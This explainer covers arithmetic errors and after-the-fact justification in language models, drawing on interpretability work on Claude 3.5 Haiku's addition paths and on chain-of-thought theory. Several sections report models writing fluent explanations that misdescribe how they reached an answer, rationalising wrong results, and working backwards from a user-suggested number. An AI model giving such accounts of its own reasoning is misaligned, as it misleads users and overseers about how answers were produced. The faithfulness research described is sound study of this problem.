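# Arithmetic errors and after-the-fact justification in small and non-reasoning language models

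## How a language model writes an answer and an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a user types a question, the model produces text that is likely to follow it. Unless the chatbot uses a separate calculator tool, the model writes the digits of a result the same way it writes any other text. On a calculation with several steps, a model that answers without writing out the steps often gives a wrong number. If the user asks for an explanation, the model will often write a fluent one that supports the wrong number. Much of this is due to the order in which the model writes the parts of its reply.

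### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a group of digits, so a long number may take several. Software turns each token of the question into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these lists, one layer after another, through many multiplications and additions. The layers' calculations use fixed numbers called parameters, which are set during training and stay the same from one question to the next. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

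Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's activations, and they change with every question. If a model has worked out an intermediate result without writing it down, the result must be somewhere in the activations. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list at one token draw on the lists at earlier tokens, so the activations at the end of a question can hold information about the whole question.

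One run through the stack is a forward pass. It ends in a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable or one chosen by a weighted lottery, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next. A reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write the procedure as a product of probabilities, where x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the upright bar means "given":

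P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on the tokens to its left. It cannot depend on the tokens to its right, because they do not exist yet.

Each token a language model writes becomes input to its next pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes two ways this helps the model. Each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers, and the text serves as an external memory from which later passes can fetch earlier results. The survey also reports an experiment in which models solved complex problems after writing rows of dots where the working would normally go, so extra passes can be useful even when the text carries no information. Without these extra tokens, the fixed number of layers limits how much a model can compute before it writes the first token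 of an answer.

### Three layouts of a reply

The following word problem has three steps. A bakery makes 17 trays of 24 rolls, sells 150 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does it fill? The bakery makes 17 × 24 = 408 rolls, has 408 − 150 = 258 left, and fills 258 ÷ 6 = 43 bags. A model can lay out its reply in three ways, shown below with invented examples.

| Layout | Reply | Text available when the model starts the answer |
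|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41 | The question |
| Answer, then explanation | 41. The bakery made 17 × 24 = 396 rolls. After selling 150 it had 246 left, and 246 ÷ 6 = 41. | The question |
| Working, then answer | 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 150 = 258. 258 ÷ 6 = 43. The answer is 43. | The question and the three steps |

The two replies that begin with 41 are instant answers because the model writes no working before the first token of the answer. In the middle row, the text after 41 is an answer-first explanation. In the bottom row, the working is a chain of thought, and it already contains 43, so the model can copy that number as its final answer.

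The answer-first explanation has only one false step, the product 396. The subtraction and the division are correct and give exactly 41, so a reader who checks only the last line will find no error.

The difference between the layouts shows up in how the probability of the whole reply splits into factors. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, sets out both orders under the names that researchers use for them, predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. For an answer with an explanation after it:

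P(answer, explanation | question) = P(answer | question) × P(explanation | question, answer)

For working with an answer after it:

P(working, answer | question) = P(working | question) × P(answer | question, working)

The joint probability of an answer and an explanation can be factored in either order, but the program generates them in only one. When the answer comes first, the program samples it from P(answer | question), which does not include the explanation. An answer of 41 is the same whether the program stops there or continues for a thousand words. The explanation cannot affect the answer because it is written afterward, but the request for an explanation can, since it is part of the question and can alter the activations.

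The answer does influence the explanation, because the model generates the explanation from P(explanation | question, answer). In most training text, an explanation agrees with the answer above it, so a likely explanation after 41 is one that arrives at 41, which may require a false product such as 396. The model can still write a correction later, but it cannot change the 41.

Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy depends on whether it writes its working before or after the answer. They wrote 1,000 problems in which a model had to find a few values hidden in about 1,000 tokens of filler (one sentence might give the secret key X as 42) and use them to calculate a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, got 91.8% right when prompted to write its working first. The same model got 29.4% right on the same problems when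 prompted to write the answer first. The gap doesn't measure arithmetic alone, because in the answer-first condition the model also had to find the hidden values before it could write any of them down.

The same experiment included LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which does not have to write from left to right. It starts from a row of blanks, guesses all of them at once, keeps the high-probability guesses and tries the others again. It can therefore leave the answer blank while it fills in reasoning that comes later in the text. LLaDA scored 69.0% with the working first and 57.3% with the answer first, a much smaller drop than Qwen's, though from a lower starting score. On the hardest formula, it left the answer blank until about step 203 of 256 but still got nearly all of those problems wrong. When Yu and colleagues forced it to fill the blanks from left to right, its answer-first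 score fell to 47.2%.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes how some of these models put the working between special markers and the final answer after them. An app can hide everything between the markers. The user may then see a number with an explanation below it, which looks like the middle row of the table even though the model wrote pages of working first.

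### Two senses of post-hoc justification

A post-hoc justification is text that supports an answer but did not produce it. Researchers use the phrase for two situations that are easy to confuse.

An explanation is sometimes called post hoc because it comes after the answer on the page. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021), a paper on training models to explain their own labels, treats predict-then-explain as a post-hoc method because the explanation depends on a label the model has already chosen. In this sense, every answer-first explanation is post hoc, whatever its quality.

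The phrase can also apply to working that comes before the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use it for cases where something inside the model has determined the answer before the chain of thought begins. They call this a pre-committed answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) similarly defines it as building the steps backwards to rationalise an answer the model already has. In the bakery problem, the activations might settle on 43 while the model is still reading the question. The model would then write 408, 258 and 43 in order, and its output would look the same as the bottom row of the table. To find out whether the answer was pre-committed, researchers have to look inside the model, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the activations.

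In the factorisation, P(answer | question, working) can depend on the working but doesn't have to. In the extreme case, the probability of 43 is the same whatever the working contains. The working may also have only a small effect. Cox and colleagues point out that a model may form its answer early and still abandon it when an experimenter gives it misleading working, so whether a model forms its answer early and whether later text can change that answer are separate questions.

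Within a single reply, a model can reach some conclusions before it starts explaining and others while it explains. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) found this with short arithmetic problems in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*: the models had solved the one-step parts before the written working began and solved the multi-step parts during it. A model can also commit to an answer gradually. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), which used puzzles with several valid solutions, three models became committed to their final solution over much of the written reasoning. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, commitment jumped by 44 percentage points around the first solution attempt it wrote out (95% interval 32 to 57, from 24 replies).

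### Why a post-hoc justification can still be true

Suppose the model had answered 43 at once and then written the three correct steps underneath. The explanation would be post hoc, and every line would be correct arithmetic, but it might not describe how the model got to 43. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable the explanation seems to a person. The explanation that ends in 41 is plausible, but its arithmetic is wrong. It could still be faithful if the activations carried a wrong product of 396 and the rest of the calculation followed from that.

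*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so the reasoning has to come first. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation reflect how the model made its decision, so an explanation written after the answer can be faithful in this sense even though it didn't cause the answer.

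One study tested the faithfulness of explanations from the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, both when the answer came before the explanation and when it came after. It inserted a random word into a question, measured how far the model's probabilities for the possible labels moved, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the word. In one example, the question was whether a description of four horses pulling a carriage fits the claim that the horses are scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" moved the probabilities by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's explanation mentioned "joyous". Over many such insertions, faithfulness is measured as the correlation, from −1 to 1, between how far a word moved the probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it, since a faithful model should mention influential words more often than words with little effect.

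On pairs of sentences like the one about the horses, the correlation for the 70-billion-parameter model was 0.411 when the explanation came after the answer and 0.304 when it came before. On a common-sense task, the correlation was lower for explanations after the answer (0.172) than for those before it (0.238). So by this measure, explanations given after the answer were not consistently less faithful. None of the tasks was arithmetic, and mentioning an influential word is much easier than describing a calculation correctly.

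Working that follows an early decision can still be faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models strongly favoured one answer from the start, they mostly gave the same answer with and without working. Unfaithful working was more common when their initial preference was weak. Reasoning from a pre-committed answer becomes a problem when that answer is wrong, but Cox and colleagues allow that it may be useful when the answer is correct.

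### Small models and non-reasoning models

A small language model has roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, though there is no official boundary. A non-reasoning model either was never trained to write a long chain of thought before answering or has that mode switched off.

A small model can be a reasoning model. In one part of *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning. In another part, the experimenters closed its reasoning channel, wrote the start of the answer line and gave it 48 tokens to finish. A non-reasoning model can also write out its working if the prompt asks for it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.8% when it did this and 29.4% when it answered instantly.

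Large commercial models also come in both modes, often under one name. OpenAI offers Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro settings in ChatGPT, depending on the user's plan. On the Free and Go plans, GPT-5.6 Luna serves both Instant and the slower Think option. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models. Users cannot tell from that description whether Luna is small, because it gives no parameter count.

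The user may also have to choose the slower mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, Instant no longer switches automatically to a higher thinking level in most Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Usage limits may also push people towards Instant. *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site ifanr, says that from December 2026 advanced reasoning on the Plus, Pro and Business plans will share one usage allowance with OpenAI's agent and coding tools, while Instant chat stays outside it. "Instant" is a product label that OpenAI explains as "Fast responses for everyday questions", so the model could still do a little hidden working before an Instant answer.

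## Adding 36 and 59: a correct answer with a false account of the method

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds two numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a non-reasoning model that Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters the model has, so outsiders can't tell whether the number falls in the range of 1 to 9 billion.

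In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to answer in one word what 36 + 59 is, and it wrote 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it had got that, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The answer and every step of the explanation are correct arithmetic, but the explanation is mostly wrong about how Haiku arrived at 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had made a rough estimate of the sum and, in parallel, used a memorised table of last digits.

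### Tracing a sum through the model

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number. A single neuron is usually involved in several unrelated computations, so its number is hard to interpret. To address this, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate Haiku's layers using 30 million artificial units, which they call features. Only a couple of hundred features are active at a typical token, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For any prompt, the researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the model's next token.

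The imitation is imperfect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports a reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest version trained on Haiku, where 0 would be a perfect copy of the layers' outputs. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show which information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Haiku, which the researchers test by changing the features in Haiku itself and observing the effect on its output.

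Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of both papers, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, which helps explain why few cases have been published.

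### Two paths to 95

The prompt for the main graph was "calc: 36+59=". The graph has two main paths that meet at the equals sign, the last token before the answer.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. This estimate is 3 too low, and this path does not correct it.

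The other path computes the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 6 and a feature for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for a sum ending in 5. This path doesn't use the tens digits, so it gives the same result for 36 + 59 and 86 + 19.

Together the two paths single out 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues draw a slightly fuller diagram that adds a path of medium precision, and they find that almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

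Researchers call the feature for the pair 6 and 9 a lookup feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs this intermediate step because of the way features (and neurons) add up their inputs. A feature is active when its total input is above some threshold. If the input from the left-hand number is g and the input from the right-hand number is h, the total is g + h, measured here from the threshold, so that the feature is active when the total is positive. Suppose a single feature had to recognise every sum ending in 5 directly from the two last digits. It would have to be active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, so both of these totals would be positive:

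g(6) + h(9) and g(7) + h(8)

Swapping the partners gives g(6) + h(8) and g(7) + h(9), which have the same combined total as the first two. At least one must therefore be positive, so the feature would also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A model can avoid this by giving pairs of endings their own features and combining those in a later layer. In Haiku, the feature for a number ending in 5 takes input from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on.

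### Plots of 10,000 sums

Lindsey and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They plotted the results for each feature on a square grid, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. The pattern in the grid shows what the feature responds to.

A feature for a first number ending in 9 produces ten parallel stripes, at 9, 19, 29 and so on. A feature for a sum near 92 produces a diagonal band, because sums such as 0 + 92, 42 + 50 and 92 + 0 lie along the same diagonal. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 produces a regular grid of separate points, including 36 + 59, 16 + 79 and 89 + 26. Of the 10,000 sums, 200 pair a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9.

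Without these plots, Ameisen and colleagues would have mislabelled some of the features. They first took a 6-and-9 feature for a feature of any sum ending in 5, because in ordinary documents a 5 tended to come next. The two are easy to tell apart in the plot, since a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also be active for 7 + 8 and would fill whole diagonals. The plots also show that the features in the graph have the same function across many sums. The researchers then examined the connections between features over all two-digit sums and found a more general version of the same structure, so the account of how Haiku adds doesn't rest on 36 + 59 alone.

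### Changing the features

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether Haiku depends on these features by reversing groups of them, setting each to the negative of its normal value, while the model added 36 and 59. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path stopped working, the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. When they reversed the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers, the estimate weakened and the last-digit path worked as before. Reversing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 left Haiku's answer uncertain over a range of 5.

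Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits, and the safer conclusion is that the two paths are largely separate and that each affects its own part of the answer. If Haiku's 98 ended in 8 because the model had lost the 6 and added 9 to itself, then taking away the 9 should have produced 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but Haiku wrote 91.

A more precise test used a prompt that doesn't look like addition. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the 6-and-9 lookup feature was active in academic citations. In one of these, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, which is the original sum with 1900 added. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.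 This is better evidence for the lookup table than the reversals because the researchers could name the new digit in advance, though it is again a single prompt. The same feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a column of costs that rose by a fixed amount, wherever the next number depended on adding a 6 and a 9.

### The reply about carrying the 1

Haiku's explanation partly matches what the researchers found. It mentions 6 + 9, and the model does combine those two digits separately. But the explanation then describes a carry followed by a sum of the tens digits. The graph shows that the model estimates the sum from both whole numbers while it computes the last digit. This estimate needs no carry, because adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 already includes the extra ten.

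Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation. They found the same features as in the shorter prompt, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the mismatch.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concludes that the model has a skill it has no insight into, because it learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, where people describe the method they learned at school. It learns to add as training adjusts its parameters until the right number becomes likely, and no text tells it which internal steps to use. The method it describes can therefore be unrelated to the one it uses.

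This is plausible, but the exchange is weak evidence for it. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" may want to know what went on in the other person's head, or may want to be shown that the answer is right. A teacher usually wants the second, and a pupil who did the sum by some private shortcut might still recite the school method. On that reading, Haiku's reply was correct and useful. The first-person, past-tense wording ("I added the ones") counts against this reading, but a model that imitates worked solutions would write it that way whatever the question meant.

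The researchers also traced only the number 95, not the words of the explanation, so the graph can't show where "carried the 1" came from. Perhaps the features that did the adding had no influence on those words, as Lindsey and colleagues suppose. Or perhaps some information about the estimate was available when Haiku wrote the explanation, but the school method was the more likely text. Either would produce the same sentence. Researchers could try to distinguish these possibilities by changing the adding features, as in the journal test, and seeing whether the explanation changed too. They could also ask many models about many sums, with questions that offer estimation as a possible answer. Anthropic's summary is more careful on this point than the paper, and says only that the mismatch "may reflect" the two ways of learning.

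On either reading, Haiku's reply is a post-hoc justification, and anyone who took it as a report of the model's method would be misled. The case can't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues did trace the written working itself for a cosine problem, and found that Haiku worked backwards from a number the user had suggested.

### Other accounts of how small models add

Several research groups have studied the same kind of sum in open models, most with 6 to 9 billion parameters, and they agree fairly well about where in the model the addition happens. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) stopped the tokens of a problem from sharing information until about halfway through the layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They then let the last token receive information from the others for just two layers, and nothing more from them after that. The model still solved over 99% of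 the three-number sums it normally gets right, and 85% of the two-number sums. So most of the adding takes place late and at the last token, which is also where Lindsey and colleagues found it in Haiku.

There is less agreement about what the layers do there. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at single neurons in four models, including Llama 3-8B and GPT-J, and found what they call a bag of heuristics, a collection of simple rules that are each followed by one neuron. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and another because the first number is even. Each such neuron makes the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, either directly or through later layers, and these effects add up. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the calculation, and the researchers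 could match 91% of the most important ones to a rule of this type.

They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Removing every neuron that followed one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules covered the same problem. Removing the neurons for all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

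Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a method much closer to a single procedure. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number *a* with a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A cosine and a sine together fix a position on a circle, so each period works like a clock dial with T hours. On the ten-hour dial, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, because only the last digit affects the position.

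The model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the ten-hour dial, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 5 is at 180 degrees. On the hundred-hour dial, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. The total is 342 degrees, the position of 95. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

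The hundred-hour dial alone would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the faster dials protect the model from small errors. As a check, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers and used that line to add. The fit was almost perfect (R² of 0.997), yet for sums up to 100 this method got fewer than 20% right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

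*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported this split between approximate and precise components. For a problem such as 15 + 93, components with long periods approximate the answer, and components with short periods, near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, distinguish 108 from nearby numbers. Haiku's two paths look like the same arrangement. Ameisen and colleagues note a similar resemblance to the work of Kantamneni and Tegmark, but they also found features in Haiku for numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, which a clock-like representation can't easily capture.

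Whether the model uses an algorithm or a collection of rules depends partly on how its computation is described. A neuron that is active for even results can be both one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics and part of a periodic representation with period two. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic components exist but consider them part of a larger mixture, and they note that the earlier evidence came from models with extra training in arithmetic. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the two groups studied different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, and their account of how it builds the sum fits Llama3.1-8B less well. They think Llama probably uses a modified method, and the main model in Nikankin and colleagues' paper is closely related to Llama3.1-8B.

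The sharpest conflict concerns the tens digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models compute the units, tens and hundreds with separate groups of neurons. They gave a model 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. Only the last digit of the output changed, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B this worked in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The separation is real, but the intervention often failed to change the answer as intended. The groups also cover about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average in Llama 3 8B, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

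In Haiku, by contrast, the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum. Nobody has run both kinds of test on the same model, so it isn't clear whether Haiku and Llama differ or whether each method detects a different part of one mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues favour a compromise. In a small check of individual neurons, they found a rule about even results in the units group and a rule about results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. A neuron that appears to represent a rough estimate of size could therefore be part of the mechanism for a single high digit.

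None of these accounts describes the model as adding from right to left and carrying as it goes. Baeumel and colleagues' account comes closest, and they tested for the carry directly. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the units group's activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units group passed on a carry, the output should have shifted towards 582. Instead, it shifted more towards 572, which has the new last digit but the old tens digit. They conclude that the model probably handles carries somewhere else.

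### What the errors look like

A mechanism like Haiku's should produce a particular kind of mistake. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model always chooses the number closest to its estimate that ends in the looked-up digit. For 36 + 59 that digit is 5, and the answer depends on the estimate as follows.

| Estimate of the sum | Closest number ending in 5 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 95 | none |
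| 98 | 95 | none |
| 88 | 85 | 10 too low |
| 102 | 105 | 10 too high |

If the estimate is off by less than 5, the answer is still correct. If it is a little further off, the answer is wrong by exactly 10 but has the correct last digit. The clock account predicts the same error, because misreading the hundred-hour dial doesn't affect the ten-hour dial. If the lookup failed, the answer would be about the right size but end in the wrong digit, like the 98 that Haiku wrote when researchers interfered with it.

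Haiku got the traced sum right, so evidence about natural errors has to come from another model. Kantamneni and Tegmark collected GPT-J's mistakes on the same 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, of which it got 80.5% right. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Nearly three quarters of them therefore had the right last digit, as expected from the table.

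Only a little more than half of GPT-J's wrong replies were numbers, so the rest weren't arithmetic errors in any useful sense. Its score also depends on the prompt's wording. Kantamneni and Tegmark told it to output only a number, while Mamidanna and colleagues gave it the bare sum, with numbers up to 100, and it scored 55.9%. Newer models of similar size make far fewer mistakes on these problems. Llama-3-8B scored 96.2% on Mamidanna and colleagues' test, and Llama3.1-8B scored 98.0% on Kantamneni and Tegmark's. The breakdown of errors therefore describes a weak model from 2021 and may not apply to newer ones.

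Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low came from forgotten carries. A child who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 writes 5 in the ones column, then adds only 3 and 5 and gets 85. If GPT-J made the same mistake, its answers would be 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. The researchers found no significant tendency of that kind. Their test can't rule out a small effect, but forgotten carries also wouldn't explain the answers that were 10 too high.

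They trace the errors instead to the last stage, where GPT-J turns its representation of the sum into an answer. The scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct one also get high scores. The scores also fall slightly as the numbers get larger, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10. Nikankin and colleagues reached a compatible result for Llama3-8B. The problems it got wrong had more matching rules, on average, than the ones it got right, although they had expected it to fail on problems that too few of its rules covered. On the problems it got wrong, the rules together raised the correct answer's score slightly less.

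## Multiplication and other multi-step problems answered without written working

Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 from a rough estimate and a memorised last digit because the estimate only had to be within 5 of the answer, or about 5%. The same method is much harder to use for 47 × 86, which is 4042. A model that chose the number ending in 2 closest to its estimate would again need an estimate within 5, but 5 is only about 0.1% of 4042. To get that close, the model has to do most of the multiplication.

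### 47 × 86 by partial products

The school method splits each number into tens and units and multiplies every part of one by every part of the other. This gives four partial products: 40 × 80 = 3200, 40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 80 = 560 and 7 × 6 = 42. Their sum is the answer:

3200 + 240 + 560 + 42 = 4042

A person who does this multiplication on paper writes 4042 at the end, but a model that answers instantly has to start with the 4 in the thousands place, before it has written any of the sums that determine that digit. The largest product is 3200, and adding only 240 or only 560 gives 3440 or 3760. The total reaches 4000 only when the model adds both. An estimate 2% too low would make the first digit a 3.

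Working from the right, as in long multiplication, shows how the digits depend on one another. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the method as a rule for each column. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on, then the total for column k is

total(k) = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

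The last digit of the total goes into the answer, and the rest becomes the carry for the next column.

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 4 | none |

The 4 in the thousands place is carried from the hundreds, which reach 40 only when the carry from the tens is added. The model has to write this 4 first, even though this method produces it last.

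### What a fixed number of layers rules out

When multiplying two two-digit numbers, a model could compute all four partial products in a single layer instead of working column by column, because the products don't depend on one another. The additions need those products, so they must happen in later layers. Each further step that depends on an earlier result uses more of the model's fixed number of layers, unless the model writes that result down and starts a new pass.

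In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) made this precise for transformers, the design of stacked layers and attention that nearly all language models use. They asked which problems a transformer can solve at every input length n, and how that changes with the number of tokens it writes before answering.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
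|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ | Deciding whether most of the inputs are 1 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best | They found no reasoning problem where this many steps would help |
| About n | Also anything a finite-state machine can do | Following a list of instructions that each change a state |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others | Solving systems of linear equations |

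TC⁰ is a class of problems that logic circuits of fixed depth can solve. Depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper, and some of its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. One forward pass fits this description because a longer question gives the model more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers.

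The results for written working come from a chain of inclusions:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set of problems that a transformer can solve after writing t tokens. The right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The left-hand side means that each written token can carry out at least one step of a Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this by constructing a transformer that simulates the machine, one step per token.

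Two other groups proved related results at about the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal report that Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a chain of thought lets transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to the problem's length.

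The theorems' limits on instant answers rest on unproved assumptions that most computer scientists believe, for instance that TC⁰ is smaller than the class that contains finite-state machines. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist in a somewhat idealised transformer, but training may not find them. Most importantly for a question like 47 × 86, the limits apply as n grows. They imply that a 28-layer model must fail at some length, but they don't give that length, which could be far beyond anything a user would type.

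Circuits of fixed depth can multiply whole numbers of any length, because they can compute all the partial products at once and add up long lists of numbers by counting. The theory therefore doesn't rule out multiplication, and if a model can't multiply two four-digit numbers without written working, the theory by itself doesn't explain why.

### Testing the limit on trained models

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to average accuracy and to already trained models. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. It proves that if a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on it, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. The limit also applies to the rows of dots that helped models in an experiment described earlier. Dots give the model more positions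 to work on in parallel, but they don't carry a result from one pass to the next, so they help only with problems that can be split into parallel parts.

To see the limit in practice, the researchers trained small transformers to combine rotations of an icosahedron, a regular solid with 20 faces. It has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. The model reads a list of these rotations and has to name the single rotation equivalent to doing them all in order. A random guess is right 1.7% of the time, and no fixed-depth circuit can do appreciably better on long enough lists.

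Models that wrote down the running result after each rotation solved every list, up to the maximum length of 128. When the researchers replaced this working with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Other models learned to answer without working, and the length of list they could solve depended on their number of layers.

| Layers | Rotations combined correctly in one pass |
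|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The number of steps a model can do grows faster than its number of layers, because one layer can combine many neighbouring pairs of rotations at once and the next layer can combine those pairs. A model with 28 layers could therefore have room for many more than 28 steps on problems that allow this kind of grouping.

But models don't always learn the method that their layers allow. He and colleagues used the same puzzle with a different set of 60 operations that has a fixed-depth solution. Without written working, their models got only 25% right at length 128. The models got everything right on a third version, which amounts to adding positions on a 60-hour dial.

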